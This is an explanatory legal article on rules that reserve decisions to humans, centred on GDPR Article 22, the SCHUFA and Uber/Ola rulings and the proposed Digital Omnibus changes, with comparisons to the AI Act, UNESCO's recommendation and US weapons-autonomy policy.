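# Decisions reserved to humans in law and international statements

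## What it means to reserve a decision to humans

Several laws, military policies and international statements reserve certain decisions to humans. This means that a person must make the decision, or be able to make it again from scratch, and that no organisation may leave it wholly to an automated system. Such rules predate modern AI. A French statute of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of them.

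Five texts matter most today. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes about individuals. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, extends to decisions about life and death. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the US armed forces. The fifth text is a 2024 statement on nuclear weapons by the presidents of the United States and China.

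A law under which "a human must decide" can leave open what the human has to do. Suppose a customer applies online for a loan of €10,000. Within seconds, the bank's software compares the application with thousands of earlier ones, estimates a 9 per cent chance of missed payments and sends a refusal because the bank's limit is 6 per cent. To comply with the law, the bank might have an employee click "confirm" on each refusal. It might have a credit officer read each file, with freedom to lend anyway. It might leave the software alone and offer a human review to customers who complain. Or its lawyers might argue that humans already decided when the credit committee set the limit. All four arrangements involve a human, but the customer's prospects differ under each.

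### Decisions, predictions, recommendations and execution

A decision settles what will happen while another outcome is still possible, and whoever makes it is accountable for it. A prediction, such as the 9 per cent, estimates a fact. A recommendation proposes an outcome ("refuse") but leaves the choice open. Execution carries out a choice already made, as when the bank's system sends the letter. In the online loan, the software does all of these without a break, so it is hard to see where a human would have to step in.

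Soldiers are more used to keeping the steps separate. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts put the enemy close by, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to engage. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The reports were predictions, the authorisation was the decision, and the shooting was the execution. Ramos immediately took responsibility for the authorisation. Ramos would have welcomed software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, but would not let it make the decision. In this case a human decided and got it wrong. Reserving a decision to a person establishes who is responsible for it. Whether that person decides better than a machine is a separate question, which a single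 memoir cannot settle.

Directive 3000.09 makes the same division in more detail. A weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, and still count as "semi-autonomous", provided that the operator keeps the decision to select the individual target or specific target group. The glossary also suggests a reply to the bank's lawyers. It counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a particular model of tank, so an operator who has chosen only the model has not yet selected a target. By the same reasoning, a committee that fixed a limit of 6 per cent chose a class of applicants but did not decide on any individual applicant. The heading of Article 22 supports this reading, since it refers to "automated individual decision-making".

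The line between a prediction and a decision is not always clear. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### Six questions for every text

To find out what a rule of this kind requires, a reader has to put six questions to it.

1. Which decisions fall under it? The feature that brings a decision under a text is the text's criterion. In the GDPR the criterion is the effect on the person: a decision must change someone's legal position or affect them to a similar degree. In the AI Act it is mostly the field of use, and the assessment of a person's creditworthiness is one of the listed fields. Other texts turn on lethality or on whether anyone can undo the result.

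2. Which human? It could be a call-centre clerk, a credit officer with the power to lend, or a manager who has never seen the file. Directive 3000.09 involves two sets of people. Commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force. Senior officials, three at each stage, approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and that approval concerns the weapon, long before anyone has a target in view.

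3. What must that human do? The least demanding answer is a signature. More demanding ones require the person to read the file, to understand how the system reached its output, or to have the authority to overturn it. Some rules require only that someone watch the system and be able to stop it.

4. When? The bank may have to wait for a person before it refuses (a prior human decision), or it may refuse first and have a person reconsider if the customer objects (human review).

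5. With what exceptions? AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, sums up the GDPR rule as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions that include contractual necessity and explicit consent. A bank would look to both. The American directive has a waiver for "urgent military need", but the waiver lifts only the senior officials' review and leaves the requirement of human judgment where it was.

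6. With what legal force? A rule may be one that a customer can take to court, or one whose breach leads to nothing worse than embarrassment.

Engineers and soldiers often sum up the third and fourth questions by describing a person's place in a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, picks an action and acts. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until that person has chosen. Operators of the Altius, a drone from the American arms maker Anduril, reportedly make the final call after the drone finds a possible target. A person is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while that person watches and can stop it, as when a ship's defences shoot down a salvo of incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision. With a person "out of the loop", the system selects and attacks targets without further intervention once someone has switched it on. Israel's Harpy drone,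 which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably belongs here, and so does the bank's refusal. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the three phrases to semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. In the directive, though, supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, not a middle category. The phrases also describe how an organisation runs a machine more than what the machine can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop", and that the drone could carry out the whole mission alone.

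### The five texts and their legal status

| Text | Issuing body | Date | Addressee | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | European Parliament and Council | 2016; in application since May 2018 | Public and private organisations that decide how to process personal data | EU regulation (binding law) |
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | 2024; amendments in force since July 2026 | Providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them | EU regulation (binding law), with some duties not yet in application |
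| Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | UNESCO General Conference | November 2021 | Member states, with ethical guidance for companies and others | Recommendation (voluntary) |
| Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense | 2012; current known edition January 2023 | The department's own components | Internal directive |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi | November 2024 | The two governments themselves | Leaders' statement (political) |

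An EU regulation binds directly in every member state, without a national law to implement it. The refused customer can complain to a data protection authority, sue the bank and claim compensation for damage. The authority can fine the bank up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act is also a regulation, but it contains no right to compensation. Anyone may complain to the national authority that supervises the market, which can impose fines.

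A regulation can also be in force before its duties apply. The Act's first major amendment, which the law firm Cooley dates to 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, will apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then the borrower has to rely on the GDPR.

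Binding law can also change. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier under Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of digital rights groups that campaigned against the change, reports that a draft compromise among the member states no longer included it. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, found that the wider package had still not been adopted on 1 July, after disagreement delayed a vote in the Council. Any change that weakens the article has to pass Parliament and the Council in public.

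A person cannot enforce a recommendation in court. UNESCO asks member states to apply its recommendation "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other measures. Anyone who wants the rule enforced first has to persuade a government to make it national law. Until then, the text is useful mainly as an argument, since a government that joined in adopting it will find it awkward to call the principle unreasonable.

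The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions About DoD Issuances* states that the department's internal directives are not "guidance" but bind the components to which they apply. An officer who ignores Directive 3000.09 breaks the department's rules and answers to superiors for it. Directives do not serve the same purpose for people outside the department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Under its *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), direction to the public or to other agencies belongs in the Code of Federal Regulations, the published body of federal rules. Directive 3000.09 gives a civilian injured by an autonomous weapon no right to sue.

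The department can rewrite the directive it issued. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave it 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and no new edition appears to be public. Congress must be told of changes within 30 days, and of waivers, but it has no veto. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, worried that the haste would weaken safeguards, sent the defence secretary a letter with questions. A statute would be harder to undo than a directive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill, approved in committee on 10 June, that would impose a framework built on human judgment while urging the military to "maximize uses"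 of the same technologies.

The leaders' statement is the weakest of the four forms. Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they signed no treaty and set up no inspections. No court could hear a complaint, and a later president of either country could drop the commitment without breaking any law, facing only diplomatic consequences. Across the five texts, the rules on graver decisions have less legal force. A borrower, for example, has more means of enforcing the rule on loans than anyone has of enforcing the rule on nuclear launch.

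### Why the texts do not add up to one list

The five texts cannot be merged into a single list of decisions that machines may not make, because their scopes differ. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the GDPR covers only the processing of personal data. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems but not cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that propose courses of action to a commander but fire nothing themselves. A text may omit a decision simply because the body that wrote it had no power over the field, so the absence of nuclear strikes from the AI Act does not imply that the EU would let software order one.

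The vocabulary is a second obstacle, because the same word means different things in different texts. In the GDPR, "intervention" means that a person steps in after the software has decided, and the customer can demand it. In Directive 3000.09, intervention is something an operator does, and a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without it. "Oversight" in the AI Act means that people monitor a system in use and can interpret, override or stop it. The British defence ministry uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" for military AI, which The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, presents alongside the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

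The Congressional Research Service takes "judgment" in the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to mean human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term with no fixed level. Campaigners and some states prefer "meaningful human control", a stricter standard under which people must understand a weapon's effects and be able to direct them. The US–China statement also uses "control" but does not define it. In the White House memorandum, "controllability" is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to what the AI Act calls oversight. UNESCO uses "determination" for the principle that ultimate responsibility stays with humans, while in American weapons policy the word can mean one commander's finding that a particular use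 of force is lawful and careful.

Whether a rule requires human oversight or a human decision matters in practice for a bank. An employee who watches loan refusals appear on a screen and can stop the software is overseeing it, but there may still be no human decision on the customer's loan.

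## Legal or similarly significant effects: GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR is the best protection for a borrower who has been refused a loan. It applies to any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (a "controller"), such as a bank, an employer or a housing office, and it protects the person the data describe (the "data subject"). Its criterion is the effect on that person, so it does not list fields such as credit or hiring.

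### The four paragraphs

Article 22(1) gives everyone a right not to be subject to a decision about them that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision is based solely on automated processing if nobody took a meaningful part in it. If a decision fails any of these conditions, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does. Such decisions usually involve profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do, but they don't have to. The EU's data protection authorities give the example of a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence, which is an automated decision even though it involves no evaluation of the driver's character.

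Paragraph 2 makes three exceptions to the rule. The first covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The authorities read "necessary" strictly: if an effective and less intrusive method exists, the controller cannot use this exception. They accept, though, that the volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. The second covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, provided that the same law lays down suitable safeguards. Germany has used this exception to let insurers decide claims automatically if they grant what the customer asked for, or if they apply binding fee scales for medical treatment and offer a human review. The third covers decisions based on the person's explicit consent. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so a bank that turns away everyone who declines an automated assessment can hardly rely on it.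 In practice, the bank needs to have a credit officer assess customers who decline.

Where a controller relies on a contract or on consent, paragraph 3 requires it to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These exceptions therefore guarantee human involvement only after the decision, and only for people who ask. Paragraph 3 does not apply to decisions authorised by law. The authorising law must provide its own safeguards, and Article 22 does not require human review to be one of them.

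Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages printed before the articles, goes further. It states that the safeguards "in any case" should include human intervention and an explanation of the decision, and that such a decision should not concern a child. Recitals guide interpretation but create no rights by themselves, and lawyers argued for years over whether this one entitled anyone to an explanation. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that Article 15, on access to one's own data, entitles a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied.

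Under paragraph 4, even when an exception applies, the decision may not ordinarily be based on data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, or on genetic data or biometric identifiers. These data may be used only if the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards must be in place. A life insurer whose software sets premiums from medical records therefore cannot rely on the contract alone. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data also count as sensitive if someone can infer one of these facts from them, as when a spouse's name reveals a person's sexual orientation.

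### From profiles to effects, 1978 to 2016

Article 22 descends from Article 2 of the French data protection act of 6 January 1978, which Parliament passed after an outcry over a plan to link government files on every citizen. Under Article 2, administrative and private decisions that involved an assessment of human conduct could not be based solely on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. This rule applied however serious or trivial the consequences, and courts faced a stricter one.

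In 1990 the European Commission used almost the same words in its first proposal for a European directive. Its amended draft of 1992 added the requirement that the decision adversely affect the person. The Commission worried at the time that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result, because it looks objective and beyond dispute, and so abdicate responsibility. The criterion had its modern form when the directive became law in 1995.

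| Text | Processing on which the decision solely rests | What brings the decision under the rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| French act of 1978, Article 2 (administrative and private decisions) | Processing that defines a profile or personality | The decision assesses human conduct | None in the article |
| Directive 95/46/EC of 1995, Article 15 | Processing intended to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or conduct | Legal effects, or an effect that is significant | A contract; an authorising law |
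| GDPR of 2016, Article 22 | Any automated processing, including profiling | Legal effects, or an effect that is "similarly" significant | A necessary contract; an authorising law; explicit consent |

The GDPR widened the rule so that a controller can no longer avoid it by showing that its software only applies a fixed condition to a person's data, without evaluating the person. But the GDPR also raised the threshold for non-legal effects by adding the word "similarly". The authorities concluded from this word that such effects must be as significant as legal ones.

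The contract exception also changed. Under the 1995 directive, the decision only had to be made "in the course of" entering into or performing a contract, and no further safeguards were needed if the customer's request was granted. The GDPR requires the decision to be necessary for the contract and has no separate rule for favourable decisions. On its wording, Article 22 covers automatic loan approvals as well as refusals, since a new loan contract has legal effects, so a bank that automates its lending needs an exception for both.

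### Defining the two kinds of effect

The GDPR does not define "legal" or "similarly significant" effects. The fullest account is in the guidelines known as WP251, which the national data protection authorities adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board, their joint body, later endorsed them. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the authorities that adopted them handle complaints.

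Under the guidelines, a decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, legal status or position under a contract. Their examples are cancelling a contract, granting or denying a benefit to which the law entitles people, such as child benefit, and refusing someone citizenship or entry to a country. The rights that a decision might affect include the freedom to associate, to vote and to go to court.

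A similarly significant effect does not change a person's legal rights but matters about as much as a legal effect. The authorities consider whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at the extreme, exclude people or discriminate against them. They acknowledge that it is hard to be more precise. Their examples are decisions that affect eligibility for credit, access to health services or university admission, or that deny someone a job opportunity.

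Read literally, Article 22 requires only non-legal effects to be significant. A legal effect counts however small it is, on the assumption that any change in a person's rights is serious enough. An automated change to a minor term of a contract may therefore come under Article 22, while a costly disadvantage that affects no legal right does so only if it is significant enough.

### Five decisions put to the test

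Refusing someone a loan has an effect covered by Article 22, usually a similarly significant effect rather than a legal one, because nobody has a right to borrow from a particular bank. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It sets no minimum sum, and the sum can be small. Dun & Bradstreet Austria began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

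The recital's other example is e-recruitment without any human intervention. The same reasoning applies, since an applicant has no right to the job, but losing the chance of one can alter the course of a working life. The employer may still be able to rely on the contract exception. The authorities describe a popular business that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may be unable to identify suitable candidates without software that first sifts out the irrelevant ones. In that case, the exception can cover the sifting. Rejected applicants then have the safeguards of paragraph 3 and can ask for a person to look at their application. The example does not extend the exception to every employer that receives many applications.

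Targeted advertising usually falls outside Article 22. The Commission held in 1992 that sending a commercial brochure to people selected by computer was not the kind of decision it had in mind. The guidelines give the example of a mainstream fashion advertisement shown to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region, who lose nothing by seeing it or not seeing it. An advertisement can still fall under the article, depending on how intrusively the advertiser has tracked people, what those people would expect, and whether the advertiser exploits a weakness. Someone in financial trouble who keeps seeing offers of high-interest loans may take one and fall further into debt. The same campaign can therefore have a significant effect on only a few of the people who see it, and an advertiser who wants to comply has to know something about the vulnerable people to protect them.

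Whether a price difference counts as a similarly significant effect depends on its size relative to what the buyer can pay. If an online shop charges one visitor €52 and another €49 for the same headphones, both can still buy them, and Article 22 does not apply. The authorities set the threshold at prohibitively high prices that effectively bar someone from a product or service. A software-generated insurance quote of four times the usual premium probably meets it if the driver cannot legally drive without insurance. For smaller differences, the buyer has to rely on consumer law. Since 2022, EU rules have required online traders to tell consumers when a price was personalised by automated decision-making, but not to lower it.

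Article 22 generally covers the blocking of an account, often because the block has a legal effect on a holder whose contract entitles them to use the account. When fraud-detection software freezes a bank account and the customer's card stops working, the customer temporarily loses a service the bank promised. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud, having found that the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. The drivers also depended on their accounts for their livelihood, so the decisions would also have met the "similarly significant" test. A block covered by Article 22 can still be lawful. Recital 71 mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which legislation may authorise automated decisions, and a bank can argue that it has to act within seconds to perform its contract safely.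 The account holder then needs a quick way to reach a human, because a review three weeks later is of limited use to someone who cannot pay the rent.

### A prohibition or a right to object

For most of the rule's existence, its opening words have been ambiguous. A "right not to be subject to" a decision could mean that nobody may make such a decision unless an exception applies, or that controllers may make it until the person objects. Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 applicants, no exception applies, and 40 of them complain. The bank has broken the law 10,000 times under the first reading, but only has to reconsider 40 cases under the second.

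The 1995 directive left the choice to member states, which chose differently. Under Germany's old data protection act, such decisions "may not" rest exclusively on automated processing. The United Kingdom let individuals send the controller a written notice requiring it not to make decisions about them that way, but those who sent no notice had much weaker protection. The UK has since replaced Article 22 with its own rules.

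The wording of the GDPR supported the second reading. Article 22 is phrased as a right, and it appears in the chapter on data subjects' rights, in the same section as the right to object, which a person has to exercise. On the day it adopted the GDPR in 2016, the EU also adopted a directive on data processing by police and prosecutors, which requires states to ensure that such decisions are "prohibited" unless a law authorises them. The legislators could have used the same word in the GDPR if they had meant a prohibition. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni argued in 2021 that Article 22(1) was best understood as a right to object.

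The structure of Article 22 suggests that paragraph 1 prohibits automated decisions, rather than only giving people a right to object to them. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, and it would have almost no purpose if automated decisions were already lawful until somebody objected. Paragraph 3 gives people human intervention in cases covered by an exception, so the exceptions would make little difference if paragraph 1 gave them only the same thing on request. In practice, someone who applies online may also never learn that no human saw the application, and people cannot object to something they do not know about.

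The data protection authorities interpreted Article 22(1) as a prohibition in WP251, and the Court of Justice confirmed in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that the article lays down a prohibition in principle. The Court also held that a breach can occur even if the person affected does not invoke the article. This interpretation binds national courts. A controller must therefore make sure an exception applies before its software makes a decision covered by the article. An authority can act against a bank that has no exception even if no customer has complained.

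### What a test of individual effects leaves out

The criterion concerns a decision's effect on one identified or identifiable person. This suits cases like that of the refused borrower, but some large harms never reach the threshold because no single person bears enough of them.

Article 22 applies to individual decisions, so it can fail to cover harm that is spread across many people or visible only as a pattern. If a shop's pricing software charges 500,000 customers €2 more each, based on what it predicts they will tolerate, they lose €1 million in total. But no customer suffers anything comparable to the loss of a legal right, so Article 22 applies to none of the decisions. If hiring software rejects 80 per cent of male applicants and 90 per cent of female applicants, each rejected woman can contest the decision about her. But a conscientious reviewer who looks only at her file may find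 a respectable reason for the rejection, and the same may happen with the next file. The disparity becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of outcomes, and Article 22 gives applicants no means of doing that.

Article 22 covers only decisions about particular people. If a bank's credit committee lowers its limit from 8 to 6 per cent, several thousand people may be unable to borrow, but the article covers the later refusals, not the change in the limit. A city that uses software to decide which night buses to cancel may cause a hospital cleaner to lose their job, but the decision is about routes and may involve no personal data. Companies and associations as such also fall outside the article, because a data subject must be a human being.

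The authorities recognized that an individual can suffer because of a group. In their hypothetical example, a credit card company cuts a customer's limit because of the repayment habits of other people who live in the same area and shop in the same places. Article 22 can cover that cut, but only because it seriously affects an individual cardholder, and the area's residents have no claim as a group.

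Other parts of the GDPR fill some of the gap. Article 35 requires controllers to carry out an impact assessment before they systematically and extensively evaluate people by automated means and base decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the results. Because this provision does not say "solely", it also covers systems in which a human makes the final decision. The assessment must address the whole operation rather than a single case. Article 80 lets non-profit organisations bring complaints on behalf of people who authorise them. Discrimination law also accepts statistical evidence of unequal treatment. But none of these provisions requires a human to make the decision that causes the collective harm.

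### The proposal to reword the article

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus (procedure 2025/0360), a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's version, under which a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

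The Commission's wording omits the word "right" and replaces a protection with a conditional permission. This makes little logical difference, because a controller that may automate a decision "only where" a condition holds may not automate it otherwise, and the Court of Justice had already found that prohibition in the present text. The Commission's wording is arguably clearer than the present one on this point.

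The more significant change was to the contract exception. The decision would still have to be necessary for the contract, but "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by solely automated means. A bank has to decide whether a customer is creditworthy before it lends, so a credit decision is necessary almost by definition. At present the authorities can object that a credit officer could make the decision, but the proposal would rule out that objection. Under the accompanying recital 38, controllers would only have to compare automated solutions with each other, and should use the less intrusive one if several are equally effective. Far more controllers could then rely on the contract exception, and their customers could request human review after an automated decision instead of having a human decide in the first place.

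The draft also had a technical flaw. It merged paragraphs 1 and 2 without updating the references to paragraph 2 in paragraphs 3 and 4. A court would probably have supplied the right reference, but it would have been awkward to leave this error in the minimum safeguards.

The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, at first appeared to drop the change, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But the Council's third compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, again contains an amendment to Article 22, in a different form.

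| | In force | Commission, November 2025 | Council, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | A "right not to be subject to" the decision | The decision "may be based solely on automated processing... only where" a condition holds | A "right not to be subject to" the decision, "unless" a condition holds |
| What must be necessary for the contract | The decision | The decision, even if a human could take it | "Such processing", though recital 38 accepts that a human could take the decision |
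| Minimum safeguards | Paragraph 3 | Paragraph 3, with a broken cross-reference | Restated as paragraph 2, with the reference corrected |
| Sensitive data | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 4, with a broken cross-reference | Restated as paragraph 3, with the reference corrected |

The Council went back to wording the provision as a right, which had caused the old dispute. This is safer than it looks because the Court of Justice interpreted that wording in 2023, and its ruling would still apply. The Council also restored the substance of the exceptions and safeguards.

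The Commission's view of necessity, however, appears to have survived. Recital 38 in the May text still lets a controller automate a decision that a person could have made. This conflicts somewhat with the new words "such processing", which suggest that the automation itself has to be necessary. It is hard to see how automation would be necessary if a human could do the job equally well. Controllers would cite the recital, and complainants would cite the article. Truth on the Market's June commentary *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) observes that what remained of several reforms had largely moved into recitals and guidance from the data protection board. Recitals have less legal force than articles, but as Recital 71 shows, they can shape how authorities and courts understand an article for years.

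The compromise text would also exempt some controllers with a direct and limited relationship to their clients, such as craftsmen, from telling people what they already know about the use of their data. The exemption would not apply to controllers that make automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22.

The governments' doubts went beyond drafting. The Commission maintained that it did not intend to weaken protection. Many delegations complained repeatedly that it had produced no impact assessment, especially for GDPR changes that could affect fundamental rights, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), a 1 June briefing for the member states' ambassadors. A fourth compromise text, which also covered the GDPR, followed that month, according to the Council's *Presidency Note* (2026).

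The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, links the German objections to cookies and the missing impact assessment, not to automated decisions. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, lists changes on AI training, biometric checks and cookies, and does not mention Article 22. The Council's wording may therefore have changed again between May and October.

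Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. In March the heads of government had asked for agreement before the end of 2026, a deadline that can no longer be met. *Ranking*, by the campaign group noyb, counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament on the GDPR and online privacy rules, so Parliament could still loosen or tighten Article 22. In December *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks in Parliament had paused because of a split within the largest group, the centre-right EPP. If the pause lasts, Parliament's position will come later than February. Until Parliament and the Council adopt a common text, the 2016 wording and the strict reading of "necessary" apply.

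## When a human counts as having decided

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a credit officer reads a customer's file and reaches an independent view, the article does not apply, as the legislators intended. But it may also appear not to apply when an employee clicks "confirm" on 1,000 refusals without opening a single file. If those clicks count as human involvement, the bank no longer needs any of Article 22's exceptions, and the customers lose their right under the article to have a person review their cases afterwards.

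The GDPR does not specify how much the human has to do. The data protection authorities, the EU's Court of Justice and an appeal court in Amsterdam have each given part of an answer.

### Authority, competence and token gestures

Under WP251, the data protection authorities' guidelines, a decision remains solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a person reviews what is in effect a software recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding.

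Regulators have kept to this standard, usually under the name "meaningful human involvement". The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) adds in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that participation has to be active. British legislators wrote the phrase into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision counts as solely automated if no meaningful human involvement went into making it. The British regulator (ICO) warns organisations in *What are the ADM safeguards?* not to confuse this involvement with the intervention that a person can request afterwards, which cannot take a decision outside the rule on solely automated decisions.

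A bank can meet the authority and competence parts of the WP251 test by appointing a credit officer with 20 years' experience and full power to lend, even if the officer spends the day clicking "confirm". It is harder to establish what the officer did with each file, because the bank keeps the records and the customer sees only a letter. Under WP251, controllers should record in their impact assessments how much humans are involved and at what stage, but controllers write those assessments themselves.

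### When a score is the decision: SCHUFA

In its SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice (CJEU) looked instead at what software had already settled before a human saw the case. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan, assuming that people will behave like others with comparable characteristics. It passes this score to lenders.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its partners, who made the actual decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in 2018 and lost in 2020. She then sued in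 the Wiesbaden administrative court, which referred the question to the CJEU.

The Court found the word "decision" in Article 22 broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The Court also found that the score affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had established that banks refuse loans "in almost all cases" to consumers with insufficient scores. The Court therefore concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

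Under the ruling, SCHUFA makes the automated decision when it issues the score, so a bank employee who later signs the refusal cannot undo it. The CJEU reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, since it decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it, since it does not know how SCHUFA calculated it. Both companies could then escape the rule by dividing the work between them.

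The ruling's reach is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The Court set no percentage of refusals at which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. A lender that refuses 99 per cent of low scorers clearly does, but one that refuses 70 per cent after reading every file could argue that it does not. The judges also considered a situation with three parties. A bank that runs its own scoring software has the information its customer needs, so it could argue that the gap does not exist in its case.

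According to a paper published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, a decision that depends mainly on an automated probability comes under Article 22 even if a human makes the final decision. This broader view seems the better reading of the Court's reasoning about effects, though it goes beyond the facts of the case. Either way, a bank with its own software still has to meet the WP251 test.

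### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three rulings in linked cases that drivers in London had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One ruling, on closed Uber accounts, concerned four drivers, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber had told them that its decision to close their accounts was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

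Uber maintained that humans had made these decisions. Its fraud software applied dozens of rules and flagged suspicious accounts, and two members of its operational risk team then decided. Internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's output. As described, this process appears to satisfy WP251, and the court of first instance had accepted it.

The appeal court overturned that finding for three of the drivers. In the English wording of the barristers at Fountain Court Chambers (2023), the staff reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary by a foundation that tracks pay and labour law, Uber gave no examples or numbers to support its account. The trade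 news site TaxiPoint reported that the staff worked remotely from an office in Kraków and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear.

The other driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview with that driver before closing the account, which the court considered enough to make actual human intervention plausible. Uber described the same procedure for all four drivers, so the interview made the difference. However, an interview shows that a human took part, but not that the human was willing to reach a different result.

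In the remaining two cases, the drivers wanted information about how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on Ola also lists an "earning profile" of each driver. Metikoš (2023) explains in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court limited the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" to solely automated decisions. The court then granted most of the requests, so it regarded much of this software as deciding alone. It also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything.

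Metikoš criticises the restriction because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and the person affected then has just as much reason to want an explanation. The Austrian data protection authority granted a request for an explanation in such a case in 2020. Under the Amsterdam reading, both the prohibition and the duty to explain the software apply only to "solely" automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid both by adding sufficiently convincing human involvement.

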